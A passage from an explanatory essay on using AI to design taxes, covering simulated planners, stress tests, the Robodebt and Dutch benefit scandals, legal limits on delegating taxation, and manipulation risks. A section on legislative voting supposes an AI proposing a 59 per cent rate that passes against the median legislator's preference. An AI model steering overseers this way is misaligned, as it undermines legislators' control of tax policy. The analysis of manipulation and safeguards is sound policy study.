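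This was a useful test, because early estimates of infection rates in a real epidemic are often wrong. But changing a parameter doesn't change the model's structure. The simulation assumed that people who recovered or got vaccinated couldn't catch the disease again. A few months after the study appeared, the Omicron variant infected large numbers of people who had already recovered or been vaccinated. A policy that relaxes restrictions as recoveries rise could respond badly to such a variant, even if it works well at every infection rate the team tested. The comparison with past policies also can't show how the planners would have done in early 2020, when governments had to act without the data the team later used to build the simulation.

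### Stress tests and robust control

A stress test estimates how a finished tax schedule would perform under specified conditions, much as bank regulators calculate whether a bank would survive a deep recession. Officials might assume that property values halve, a tenth of jobs disappear or the elasticity doubles, then check the effect on revenue and on the incomes of the poorest households. The four scenarios that Dynan and colleagues describe would be a reasonable start. In the harshest, productivity grows a full percentage point faster than the CBO projects, the number of workers falls by 6 per cent, and all the additional income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of the population.

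Officials can rehearse their own decisions as well. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) summarises 26 games run by RAND in which participants worked through severe economic disruption from AI and listed the capabilities, playbooks and other preparations they thought they would need. Games like this can show that nobody has the authority or the data to act, which a simulation of taxpayers would not show. However, participants may be wrong about which preparations would help.

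*Robustness*, a 2008 book by the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, adapts an engineering method called robust control to economics. The policy designer starts with their best model of the economy but doesn't fully trust it. They imagine an opponent who can alter the model to make the chosen policy do badly, but who is penalized more the further the altered model is from the original. The designer picks the policy that does best against this opponent.

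In the single-rate example, the shock might have a 10 per cent chance under the best model. If the penalty is very high, the opponent keeps that probability at 10 per cent and the designer chooses a rate of 78 per cent. If the penalty is close to zero, the opponent makes the shock certain and the designer chooses a rate of 50 per cent. The size of the penalty therefore represents how much the designer trusts the model, and somebody has to choose it. Hansen and Sargent's method is best suited to models that are slightly wrong in ways that past data can't rule out. If the designer's model leaves out machines that replace workers, an opponent who can only alter the model's probabilities can't add them.

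### What would validate DeepMind's policy ranking?

*Economic Policy for AGI*, a 2026 paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, uses an automated evaluation with multiple AI agents to compare 24 labour, welfare and tax policies under different degrees of disruption. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking.) The scenarios range from mild, temporary job losses to a theoretical economy without human labour. The paper recommends a phased "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax and supported by targeted industrial policy.

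Under a negative income tax, people with low incomes receive money from the tax system instead of paying into it. Suppose the government guarantees everyone $12,000 a year and taxes all earnings at 40 per cent. Someone who earns nothing receives $12,000, someone who earns $30,000 neither pays nor receives anything, and someone who earns $50,000 pays $8,000. A person who loses their job moves from paying to receiving without waiting for a new law, which is an advantage when nobody knows how many jobs will disappear.

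The weakness of this tax is that it protects households from a shock by passing the loss to the treasury. If 100 people each earn $50,000, the tax leaves $800,000 a year for everything else the government does. That falls to $600,000 if ten of them lose their jobs, and to nothing if 40 do. Under heavy automation, the government would therefore need another source of revenue. Price and Suresh similarly say that an income programme would require robust funding.

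Nobody can check the ranking against an economy without human labour, because none has existed. Researchers could check it for milder shocks by giving the evaluation only what people knew in early 2008 or early 2020 and comparing its ranking with what later worked. If its agents use language models, their training data may include how those crises turned out, so obscure or invented cases would make a fairer test. In several US experiments with a negative income tax between 1968 and 1982, people who received the payments worked somewhat less. This is evidence about one effect of the policy in an ordinary labour market, and that effect would matter much less in an economy with few jobs to fill.

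Researchers can test the ranking's stability more easily. They could replace the agents' underlying model, remove a scenario or change the weight on each goal, and see whether the negative income tax still ranks first. The choice of goals could greatly affect the ranking. *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), a DeepMind essay with the same title, evaluates eleven policies on democratic empowerment and feasibility as well as on welfare and on durability across scenarios. A policy that protects incomes well could do poorly on the other criteria.

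As in the single-rate example, an extreme scenario can greatly change the least-regret choice, so whether the scenarios include the economy without labour may matter more than how the agents reason about it. A stable ranking could still be wrong if the agents share a mistake learned from the same books and articles. For now, the ranking is best treated as a shortlist for economists to examine.

### Automatic triggers

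A legislature can decide in advance what should happen when a statistic crosses a threshold. Claudia Sahm, an American economist, proposed in 2019 that the government should send people money automatically when unemployment, averaged over three months, rises half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. People know the rule beforehand, and nobody has to recognise the recession or negotiate a response.

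A trigger built for recessions could miss automation. In the harshest scenario from Dynan and colleagues, the unemployment rate rises by 2 percentage points and the share of people in the labour force falls by 4. These changes take about 30 years, so unemployment rises by less than a tenth of a point in an average year, which might never reach Sahm's threshold by itself. A trigger tied to falling GDP would do no better, because GDP grows faster than usual in this scenario. Labour's share of national income would be a more useful signal. If it fell well below the 57 to 64 per cent that ITIF reports, officials would have a strong reason to stop relying on a design tuned to wages.

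### Would an AI adapt faster than a legislature?

An AI could recalculate a tax schedule every month, while a legislature may take years to change one. In the single-rate example, the government loses 36 per cent of the revenue it could have raised in each year that it keeps the old 80 per cent rate after the shock. Zheng and colleagues' planner already resets its rates every tax year. Resetting them faster would seem to help, if the law allowed it.

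Frequent changes in tax rates do harm even when the average rate stays the same. In the example, with an elasticity of 1, a steady rate of 50 per cent raises 25 each year, while alternating between 30 and 70 per cent raises 21 each year, or 16 per cent less. The American economist Robert Barro argued in 1979 that governments should for this reason keep rates fairly steady and borrow in bad years. The example leaves out taxpayers who move income into the years with low rates, and firms that put off building a factory because they can't predict what it will earn after tax.

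Speed helps only if the AI can tell a real shock from an ordinary bad year. Suppose two such shocks hit in a century, and an AI responds to each after one year while a legislature takes three. The AI avoids four years of losses at 9 a year, or 36. But each time it wrongly cuts the rate to 50 per cent for a year when the elasticity is still 0.25, the government loses 11.5. Four false alarms in the century would cancel the advantage, assuming the legislature raises none. Economists still disagree about the elasticity after decades of research with full tax records, so an AI with one year of new data would have trouble raising fewer than four false alarms.

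Legislatures can also move quickly when a disaster is obvious. Congress passed the CARES Act, which sent payments to most American households, two weeks after the president declared a national emergency in March 2020. The act created programmes that no existing tax schedule contained, whereas a planner trained by reinforcement learning can choose only from the actions its programmers gave it. A language model could suggest a new programme, and could learn of a hurricane from the news before it showed up in tax data. Legislatures are probably slower to respond to gradual changes like a falling labour share, which never produce an emergency.

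An AI may be most useful before a shock, when it has time to test thousands of combinations of tax schedule and disaster. It could prepare a few alternative schedules, each with a stated condition for using it, and the legislature could debate and pass them in advance. Taxpayers would then know what to expect, and the government could respond quickly to the shocks it had planned for. Officials would have to improvise for any other shock, with or without AI. Researchers could test which designer copes better by giving both the same information about an unfamiliar shock and the same deadline, then comparing their regret.

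## What can go wrong when the design becomes law and software?

A tax schedule that does well in a simulation is only a list of rates. Before anyone can pay the tax, lawyers have to write it into a statute, programmers have to turn the statute into software, and officials have to load the data, send out bills and handle appeals. If anyone makes a mistake at any of these steps, the country ends up with a different tax from the one the AI tested.

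Suppose an AI recommends a tax of 40 per cent on yearly income above $50,000 and no tax below that. The typical drafting mistake is to write a slightly different rule. If the statute says that anyone who earns more than $50,000 pays 40 per cent of their income, a person who earns $50,001 owes about $20,000 instead of 40 cents.

The typical coding mistake is to simplify the statute. A payroll program might divide the yearly threshold by twelve and tax monthly pay above $4,167. Someone who earns $10,000 a month for five months and nothing in the other seven owes no tax under the recommended schedule, but the program withholds about $11,700. They get it back only if another part of the software checks the yearly total.

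The data may also not fit the legal question, or an employer may appear under two names, so that the software counts the same wages twice. A notice may go to an old address, or state an amount due without showing how the office calculated it. When someone appeals and wins, officials may correct that one bill but not the software, so people affected by the same error who didn't appeal still pay too much. Using a language model to write the code could introduce further errors in the tax calculation.

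### What tax offices use AI for

As of December 2026, no national government has publicly adopted or piloted an income tax that an AI designed. The nearest candidate is the 2025 American tariff formula, but nobody has shown that a chatbot produced it.

Tax offices use AI to help collect taxes, but the law sets the rates. The US Internal Revenue Service announced in 2023 that AI would help it choose large partnerships to audit, and it uses automated voice and chat systems to answer taxpayers' questions. France's tax office uses image recognition on aerial photographs to find undeclared swimming pools, which increase a home's property tax. By 2022, a trial in nine départements had found more than 20,000 pools, worth about €10 million in tax.

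The best evidence on deployment therefore comes from automated tax and benefit administration, which involves collection rather than design. Much of this automation isn't AI. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* points out that governments automated decisions before AI existed, often with simple fixed rules. But an AI-designed tax would need the same kinds of offices, databases and letters, and two well-documented failures show what can go wrong with them.

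### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme, nicknamed Robodebt, to recover welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints the commission's overview, which explains how the scheme worked.

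Australian income support depends on what a person earns in each fortnight, so that people get help when they have little or no work. Recipients reported their earnings to the Department of Human Services every fortnight. The tax office had separate figures from employers, but often only an annual total. Robodebt's software divided that total evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

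Someone might earn $26,000 in 10 fortnights, claim no benefit while working, and then have no work for the other 16. The software averages the $26,000 over the year's 26 fortnights, which gives $1,000 for each, so it treats the person's 16 truthful reports of no income as false.

To see how this became a debt, suppose a simplified benefit pays $500 a fortnight, and a recipient loses 50 cents of it for every dollar earned above $100. At an assumed income of $1,000 a fortnight, the person would be entitled to only $50, so the software calculates an overpayment of $450 for each of the 16 fortnights, or $7,200 in total. The scheme could also add a 10 per cent penalty, bringing the bill to $7,920 for a person who owes nothing.

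This fault arose in ordinary cases. Anyone whose earnings vary earns less than their average in some fortnights, and if they were on benefits in those fortnights, averaging makes an honest report look too low. According to The Conversation's *Why Robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, fewer than 3 per cent of people on youth payments had stable income over a financial year, compared with around 5 per cent on the main unemployment payment and 5 to 10 per cent on parenting payments. The software's assumption of stable income was therefore false for at least nine in ten people in each group.

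For years before Robodebt, the department had treated a mismatch between its records and the tax office's as a reason to investigate. Compliance officers reviewed the roughly 20,000 files a year with the largest discrepancies and could ask employers for exact pay dates. Robodebt covered 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, and recipients had to disprove the debt themselves. Some needed payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. To push people online, staff left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters.

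Many people never answered the letters, some of which went to addresses that were years out of date. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of recipients made contact. If someone didn't respond, the software averaged their income and raised a debt. Others logged on and confirmed a correct yearly total, with no warning that the software would then average it. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

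Officials knew about the legal problem before the scheme began. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 said the scheme would need new legislation. The proposal that reached the cabinet the following month didn't mention averaging and said no legislation was necessary.

Later warnings had little effect. An appeals tribunal repeatedly cancelled debts because averaging could not prove them. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish such decisions. In August 2018, an outside law firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible, and the department that had commissioned the advice never had it finalised. The government stopped relying on averaging alone only in November 2019, after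 its Solicitor-General advised that averaged income could not establish a debt without other evidence. The Federal Court then made a declaration to the same effect.

Justice Beach (2026) states in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* that the Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million of it from roughly 381,000. The government agreed to refund that money and cancel the remaining debts. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) approved a further $112 million to settle a class action. After the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, Beach set that settlement aside and approved another $475 million in compensation in June 2026. He also noted many documented deaths connected to the debts. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation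 Myrtleford* (2026) found serious corrupt conduct by two officials but referred nobody for prosecution.

SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts Robodebt's cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. That figure seems to include about $1 billion in cancelled debts that nobody had paid, so the cash cost was probably lower. Still, the budget package that contained Robodebt was supposed to save $1.7 billion over five years.

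### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax office pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare, and parents have to pay part of the cost themselves. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020) explains that a parent who failed to pay some of that share, or made another administrative error, could lose the allowance for the whole year. Someone who had received €10,000 and left €300 of their own share unpaid could have to repay all of it. If officials suspected bad faith, they refused a personal repayment plan and demanded the money in 24 monthly instalments, which in this example would be about €417 each.

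In 2004, the government's legal advisers recommended a hardship clause that would let officials depart from the rules in extreme cases. The cabinet rejected it because it wanted the benefits office to work like a machine, and exceptions would slow it down. From 2013 the office also had a financial reason to be strict, because it received €25 million for extra checks and had to recoup that amount every year by reducing incorrect payments.

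AI played a part here, unlike in Robodebt. The office used a self-learning model to flag suspect applications for staff to check, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. The Dutch data protection authority found this discriminatory. But the model didn't create the all-or-nothing rule, and people made many of the harmful decisions. NL Times' *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal* (2023) quotes testimony that "they were not automated decisions".

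Social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). The government resigned in January 2021. By the end of 2025, the Dutch state had recognised 43,753 victims and spent about €6.9 billion on redress, according to the House of Representatives' *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). Each recognised victim gets at least €30,000.

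### What the two affairs have in common

The Australian government assumed that people earn the same amount every fortnight, and the Dutch government assumed that an error in the paperwork probably meant fraud. Both assumptions were false, and the governments applied them to very large numbers of people. A rule that the whole office follows repeats a mistake in every similar case, so it harms more people than a single official who makes the same mistake in their own files.

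The burden of proof also moved to citizens who were badly placed to meet it. In Australia this hid the fault too, because the software raised a debt when someone did not respond. An official who saw few objections could have concluded that most of the debts were real.

Both governments had many warnings. The Dutch ombudsman had published critical reports since 2010, but the courts accepted the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. A second parliamentary inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), blamed the cabinet, parliament, the agencies and the courts, and concluded that the underlying patterns persist.

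Simulated economies leave out the work of administering a tax. In the AI Economist, every worker pays the right tax immediately, without payslips or lawyers. Training there doesn't reward a planner for choosing a tax that an office can administer, so the planner could recommend one that depends on data the office doesn't have. Such a tax would tempt officials to estimate the missing data, as they did in Australia.

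### Writing the law as code

Catala, a programming language from the French research institute Inria, is meant to prevent mistakes in translating a statute into software. Programmers copy the statute into a file and write the code for each paragraph directly beneath it, so that a lawyer can check the two together. Statutes often state a general rule in one place and its exceptions in another, and Catala lets programmers do the same, attaching each exception to the rule it changes. If two exceptions apply to the same person and nobody has specified which one prevails, the program reports an error instead of choosing one.

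Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko introduced the language in 2021. They used it to translate the French rules on family benefits and found a bug in the government's official implementation. This is good evidence that the method catches real mistakes, though it comes from one small part of the law.

Catala would have helped only partly with Robodebt. Australian law requires income to be counted for each fortnight, so a faithful translation into code would have needed up to 26 income figures for a year, and the tax office often had only one. The programmers would have noticed the gap, but their managers could still have told them to fill it by averaging. In the Netherlands, a faithful program might have changed nothing, because the courts also read the law as all-or-nothing.

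Publishing the code at least lets outsiders object. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts, explain automated decisions in plain language and give people a clear way to seek review. It also called for the appeals body to publish important decisions, which would make it harder for departments to correct one case and ignore the rest. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the legal scholar Terry Carney judges that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes.

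### Pilots and trials

The simplest test is to calculate everyone's bill under the new law without charging anyone, then have experienced staff recalculate a random sample by hand. If 5 per cent of the bills are wrong, a sample of 400 should contain about 20 wrong ones. The tax office can repeat this every month after the launch. These checks measure errors better than counting appeals does, since many people with a wrong bill never appeal.

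A pilot needs a larger sample to catch rare faults. If a fault affects one taxpayer in 1,000, a random pilot of 1,000 people has a 37 per cent chance of missing it. With 3,000 people, the chance falls to 5 per cent. In a country with 10 million taxpayers, the same fault would produce 10,000 wrong bills.

Robodebt's fault was so common that checking 100 files against payslips would almost certainly have exposed it. The department ran pilots but never evaluated them properly. In September 2016, it went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week. A pilot protects people only if someone has the authority to stop the launch when the results are bad.

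A government has to charge a tax to learn how people respond to it. In a randomised trial, a lottery decides who faces the new tax schedule, so differences between the groups should come from the tax and not from who chose to take part. Such trials raise legal problems where the constitution requires equal treatment of taxpayers. As with one-off rebates, people also know that a trial will end, so they may respond differently than they would to a permanent change.

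A small trial also can't show how a tax changes wages and prices. Suppose plumbers charge $80 an hour, and a trial taxes one plumber in a hundred $10 an hour. Those plumbers can't raise their prices, because customers would go to untaxed plumbers. They keep $70 an hour, and some of them work less.

If the government then taxes every plumber, some leave the trade and customers have fewer plumbers to hire. The price might rise to $85, so plumbers keep $75. The trial therefore overestimated how much plumbers would lose and how far they would cut their hours. It also left out the extra $5 an hour that customers pay, which could matter a lot to a government that cares about poor households. Trade between workers had similar effects in the AI Economist.

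Governments can measure some of these effects by varying the share of people included in a trial from one area to another. Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and colleagues did this with a French programme that offered young graduates help finding work, and reported in 2013 that its gains came partly at the expense of job seekers who didn't get help. A trial that only compared job seekers with and without help in the same town would have overstated the programme's benefits. A tax trial could also vary the share of taxpayers included in each town, but it would still miss changes that spread across the country, such as a fall in national saving.

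### Phasing, expiry dates and costing

Introducing a tax region by region limits the number of people a fault can harm, and it can reveal some of the price effects that a small trial misses. But a government may ignore the results. Britain introduced the poll tax, a flat local charge on nearly every adult, in Scotland in 1989. Many Scots refused to pay. The government extended the tax to England and Wales in 1990 anyway, faced riots and more refusals to pay, and replaced it in 1993. A law could instead set a condition for each stage. For example, it could allow the tax to move to the next region only if fewer than 1 per cent of a random sample of bills are wrong.

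An expiry date forces the legislature to vote again to keep the tax, so an AI-designed schedule wouldn't survive just because nobody repealed it. The American record suggests this is a weak check. Congress set most of its 2017 cuts in personal income tax to expire at the end of 2025, then made most of them permanent in July 2025. The expiry date had also made the cuts look cheaper, because the official estimates covered ten years and the cuts applied in only eight of them.

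Independent costing could have raised doubts about Robodebt before it began. The department expected $1.1 billion from its 866,857 reviews, or about $1,270 each. But its officers had already been reviewing the files with the largest discrepancies, so the rest would probably yield less. The Royal Commission recommended that officials document the data behind such assumptions and give it to the finance department, which could then test them. Whoever costs an AI-designed tax should use a separately built model.

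### A tested way back

Going back to the old rules is much harder than switching off the software, because officials also have to work out who paid too much. In the Dutch recovery, for example, a quick first check rejected 14,805 parents whom a fuller review later recognised as victims. Judges ordered the recovery office 17,937 times to decide a case by a set date, and the office missed 14,083 of those deadlines.

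The office may also have made the opposite mistake. NL Times (2026) reported that some 20,000 parents may have received compensation they weren't entitled to. Officials had assumed that their records of letters were incomplete, so they believed parents who said they had never received one. The ministry replied that it couldn't tell how many payments were wrong without reassessing every file.

A tax office can prepare to reverse a new tax policy before launching it. It can keep the old software running, and store each bill with the data and version of the rules used to calculate it, along with any related letters. It can then reverse a batch of test bills and measure how long correct refunds take. The legislature can state in the original law what would bring the old rates back, from what date they would apply, and who would get a refund.

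## Who may decide the tax, and who answers for it?

In most democracies, only the legislature can create a tax or give someone else permission to change one. The principle goes back at least to 1215, when England's barons made King John promise not to levy certain payments without the kingdom's general consent. Since 1689, English law has barred the Crown from raising money without Parliament's agreement. A king who needed money had to summon Parliament and hear its complaints, which gave its members influence over much more than taxes.

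The other reason is consent. A tax takes people's money whether or not they agree to it, and a government can't ask every taxpayer, so representatives agree on their behalf. Taxpayers who think their representatives agreed to too much can vote them out.

An AI can advise on taxes anywhere, because legislators can take ideas from any source. Whether it may set a rate depends on how much of the power to tax a constitution lets the legislature delegate. Japan's constitution allows tax changes by law or under conditions that a law lays down, so a statute could let someone else set a rate within limits. Britain had a statute like this from 1961, when Parliament allowed the Chancellor to raise or lower the main taxes on spending by up to a tenth between budgets. An AI could set rates within similar limits. Article 34 of France's constitution requires a statute to fix the base, rates and collection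 method of every tax, so on a strict reading an AI could draft a French tax schedule but not set it.

### The 2026 tariff ruling

The American tariffs of April 2025, which were based on a faulty formula, led to a U.S. Supreme Court ruling on who may tax. President Trump had declared national emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president "regulate" imports in an emergency but never mentions tariffs. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six of the nine justices held that the act doesn't authorise tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a tariff is a tax, that the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress, and that the government could not name any statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax.

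The six disagreed about how demanding the test should be. Roberts and two others relied partly on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to use clear words when it gives away a power of great economic or political importance. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough.

The power the government claimed resembles that of a fully automatic AI planner. It would have let the president tax any product from any country, at any rate and for any length of time, and change the rates at will. Less than a week after imposing the trade-deficit tariffs, he raised the rate on Chinese goods from 34 to 84 per cent, and the next day to 125 per cent. When Congress knowingly delegated tariff powers in the past, it set limits. One statute caps the tariff at 15 per cent and 150 days. Others require an investigation and public hearings first.

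The government had to refund the importers. Wiseman (2026) reports in *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall knocked down* that monthly revenue from import taxes fell from a peak of more than $31.4 billion in October 2025 to $22 billion in March and April 2026. The president turned to the statute with the 150-day limit and imposed a 10 per cent tariff worldwide. That July, trade lawyers expected him to replace it with larger tariffs under another law. The ruling therefore left the president able to tax imports, but only under powers that Congress had limited. A government that let an AI set taxes without clear authority would also risk having to refund them, even if the AI's calculations were correct.

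### How much can Congress hand over?

The tariff case was about whether Congress had delegated a power, but the year before, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether Congress may delegate one. American telephone companies pay a levy that subsidises service for poor households, rural areas, schools and libraries. Every quarter, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the rate by dividing the programme's projected costs by the companies' projected revenue. If the costs are $2 billion and the revenue is $8 billion, each company pays 25 per cent of its revenue. The actual rate in early 2022 was 25.2 per cent.

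Congress never set this rate or a cap on it. Consumers' Research, the group that sued, argued that any law delegating a tax needs a numerical limit. The Court disagreed by six votes to three. It held that Congress only had to make clear the general policy and the limits of the agency's authority. Congress had done so by requiring contributions "sufficient" for a programme whose purposes it had defined, which means the FCC may collect no more and no less than that programme needs.

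The Court also allowed a private non-profit company to make the projections, because the FCC can revise them and has the final say. The justices contrasted this arrangement with a law the Court struck down in 1936, which let some coal producers set rules for the whole industry. The Court had rejected that law because the producers' interests often conflicted with other people's.

On this reasoning, Congress could probably let an agency set income tax rates within stated goals and limits, and the agency could probably take its figures from an AI. A law that gave an AI company the final say would be much harder to defend, especially because the company would pay some of the taxes itself. No American court has ruled on either arrangement.

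Officials would also have to review the AI's figures properly. The telephone levy takes effect if the FCC does nothing for 14 days. That may be acceptable for a fraction that anyone can check, but if officials let seven rates from a neural network take effect the same way, they would have approved a policy that none of them understood.

### The case for delegation

Many democracies already let unelected experts set interest rates. Alan Blinder, a Princeton economist who had recently been vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, asked in *Is Government Too Political?* (1997) why taxes should be different. He gave three reasons for the bank's independence: the subject is technical, the effects take a long time to appear, and the pain of fighting inflation comes before the benefit, so politicians who face an election soon will be tempted to put it off. Blinder noted that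 much the same is true of tax reform, which can take years to bring benefits and imposes costs on households and firms while they adjust.

He sketched an independent tax authority, without necessarily advocating one. Congress would decide whether to tax income or spending, how much to redistribute, and whether to encourage activities such as saving or home ownership. Presidential appointees with fixed terms, supported by a technical staff, would work out the details. They would have to explain their reasoning and publish the supporting material. Congress could let the appointees make limited decisions themselves, or it could vote yes or no on their whole package. It had already voted that way on closures of military bases, which members could never agree on one at a time.

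The economists Alesina and Tabellini cite a proposal similar to Blinder's. In 1999, the Business Council of Australia proposed that an independent agency set taxes within limits chosen by the legislature.

An AI could strengthen parts of this case. Blinder complained that Congress's implicit goals form an "unprincipled and inconsistent hodgepodge". A planner trained on one stated objective would apply it to every bracket. Campaign donations and the prospect of a job at an accounting firm wouldn't influence it, and it could work out the effect of every proposed amendment before the vote. But lobbyists would turn to the people who write the objective, choose the parameters and supply the model.

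### Is a tax like an interest rate?

Designing a tax means deciding who bears a burden, and Blinder accepted that expertise can't settle who ought to. He argued that monetary policy affects most people in broadly similar ways, while the details of a tax code benefit and harm identifiable groups. He called it "a genuine dilemma" that decisions of this kind suffer most from interest groups, which is a reason to leave them to experts, but also depend most on values, which is a reason not to.

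It is also harder to tell whether a tax authority is doing its job than whether a central bank is. Anyone can compare inflation with the bank's target every month, but nobody publishes a similar figure for whether the tax burden is fair.

Supporters of delegation can answer that the legislature should set the distributive goal itself. With an AI planner, it could vote on g, the weight on top earners' losses in the Saez formula. But few legislators would know what they were voting for. With a Pareto parameter of 1.5 and an elasticity of 0.25, for example, raising g from 0.2 to 0.5 lowers the best top rate from 68 to 57 per cent. It would be more honest to show legislators the tax schedule each weight produces, with sample tax bills, and let them vote on those.

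Whoever proposes the schedule has a lot of power, even if the legislature has the final vote. Suppose the top rate is 40 per cent, the legislator in the middle wants 50, and everyone votes for whichever option is closer to their own preference. If the AI proposes 59 per cent and members can only accept or reject it, the proposal passes, because 59 is closer to 50 than 40 is. The new rate is 9 points higher than the middle legislator wanted, and the AI got it passed without breaking any rule.

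Allowing amendments would solve that problem but bring back the bargaining that Blinder's single vote was meant to prevent. Another option is to commission several designs from competing teams, so that the legislator in the middle could reject 59 per cent in favour of a rival team's 52 per cent.

Voters also need to be able to remove whoever decides. Blinder wanted the authority's leaders to be political appointees whom the government could dismiss for good cause, and he wrote that "delegated authority must be retrievable". Officials can replace an AI model, but a committee can't question it under oath about why it didn't act on a warning. So a named official who can be dismissed would have to adopt the tax schedule. Taking the power back also requires people with the skills to use it. If a finance ministry let its tax economists go because the AI did their work, the legislature would still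 have the legal right to design taxes but no practical way to do it.

Supporters can fairly reply that accountability is already weak. Hundreds of legislators vote on a long tax bill, and a voter who dislikes one clause can rarely find out who wanted it. Blinder thought making politicians state their goals openly might increase accountability. That seems right if the goals are specific. If the law requires only a fair and efficient tax, the AI's developers will decide what "fair" means.

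### What the model's owner could do

Zheng and colleagues warn that someone could manipulate a future version of the AI Economist to increase inequality and hide this behind the results of an AI system. Karten and colleagues warn that people could use their own system to favour select groups, or to write persuasive but misleading economic arguments.

An owner who wanted lower taxes on the rich could set the elasticity for top earners at 0.5 instead of 0.25, which would cut the revenue-maximising top rate by 16 points. A reviewer could find this manipulation very hard to spot, because both values are within the range of published estimates.

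Zheng and colleagues released their simulation as open source, and they want any real policy to be based on code that people can inspect. Inspection would expose a false elasticity or a strange objective, but it would not stop an owner from choosing among the results. Training runs with the same settings produce somewhat different tax schedules, so the owner could train the planner 50 times, publish the schedule that suited them best, and truthfully say that the code was sound. To prevent this, the government could fix the number of runs and the random seeds in advance, and publish every result.

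A commercial language model is harder to check, because outsiders usually can't retrain it or see its training data. Its supplier also has a financial interest in how governments tax profits, capital gains and data centres. Officials could at least give the same task to models from several companies and investigate any differences between the proposals, though the companies may share that interest.

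The present system is open to manipulation too. A lobbyist can persuade a legislator in private, and no one can rerun the legislator's decision without the lobbyist's influence. If an AI designs the tax, investigators can change one input and see how the tax changes. This is an advantage only if the government has secured access to the model before it depends on the results.

### What explanation is a taxpayer owed?

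The tax office can easily explain how it calculated a taxpayer's bill, however strange the schedule, because anyone can apply seven rates to an income. Explaining why the rates are what they are is harder. Zheng and colleagues could offer no intuitive explanation of their AI's schedules, and they treat the peculiarities as evidence that the method adapts to each setting. But a flaw in the simulation could equally produce them, and without an explanation it is hard to tell which is the cause.

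How much explanation the law requires depends on who adopts the tax. American courts generally uphold a tax that Congress has passed if they can imagine any rational reason for it. An agency, however, has to explain its decision and connect it to the evidence. An agency that chose a tax schedule because an AI model scored it highest might satisfy a court if it could defend the objective, the parameters and the tests, but not if it had simply accepted the output.

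Germany's Federal Constitutional Court also requires income tax to follow people's ability to pay unless lawmakers have a good reason to depart from that. In 2008 it struck down a cut in the deduction for commuting because the need for revenue was not a good enough reason. A schedule like the one in the tax-gaming example, with 60 per cent on middle incomes and 10 per cent on lower and higher ones, would face the same test. The government would have to explain why someone who earns 160 coins pays 48 per cent of their income when someone who earns 280 pays 31 per cent.

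Laws on automated decisions mostly protect individuals, such as a person who receives a tax bill. The European Union's data protection regulation restricts fully automated decisions that have legal effects on an individual, though a national law can permit them with safeguards. An automated tax bill is such a decision, but a tax schedule that applies to everybody probably is not. The EU's AI Act lists AI that decides who gets public benefits as high-risk, but not AI that sets tax rates. The closest precedent is a 2018 ruling by France's Constitutional Council that officials may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without their control and approval. An AI system that reset the tax rates every year and sent out the bills by itself would seem to break that rule.

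A government could avoid much of this difficulty by choosing a simpler tax. Zheng and colleagues believe this would reduce welfare somewhat, but they leave measuring the loss to future research. Their planner outperformed the Saez tax, which economists can at least derive and explain, by roughly 2 to 12 per cent. That gap is only a rough estimate of the loss, because the planner also had more information. Mirrlees's best schedules were close to a flat rate with a cash payment, so the loss may be small in some economies.

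A team could measure how much requiring an explainable tax lowers the planner's score by training the planner twice, the second time allowing only schedules in which the rate never falls as income rises. If the score dropped from 100 to 98, legislators could decide whether being able to explain the tax is worth the two points. The real loss would probably be smaller, because simulated workers learn the rates without effort, while real people have to understand them. Rising rates also remove the gain from bunching income into high-earning years.

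### Elections among language models

One response to the objection that nobody elected an AI planner is to let people vote for it. Karten and colleagues tried this in the LLM Economist. At the end of each tax year, the simulated workers read the candidates' platforms and voted to keep the current planner or replace it with a challenger.

In a society of three workers, two repeatedly elected each other leader. Their utility stayed at around 8,000, while the third worker's was about 25 per cent lower. Karten and colleagues call this a "tyranny of the masses". With 100 workers, the leader changed almost every year, and each new leader reset the taxes. Welfare jumped when a leader happened to find a very good tax schedule and drifted when a poor leader won. The team concludes that elections can do better than a fixed optimal tax when people want different things.

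Majority voting explains the three-worker result, with or without AI. Suppose three people vote on how to divide $90. An equal split loses to one that gives two of them $45 each and the third nothing. The person left out can then win by offering one of the two $60 and keeping $30. For any split, some majority would do better under another. In the simulation, the two workers surprisingly stayed together, which might reflect the small language model that played them more than anything about politics.

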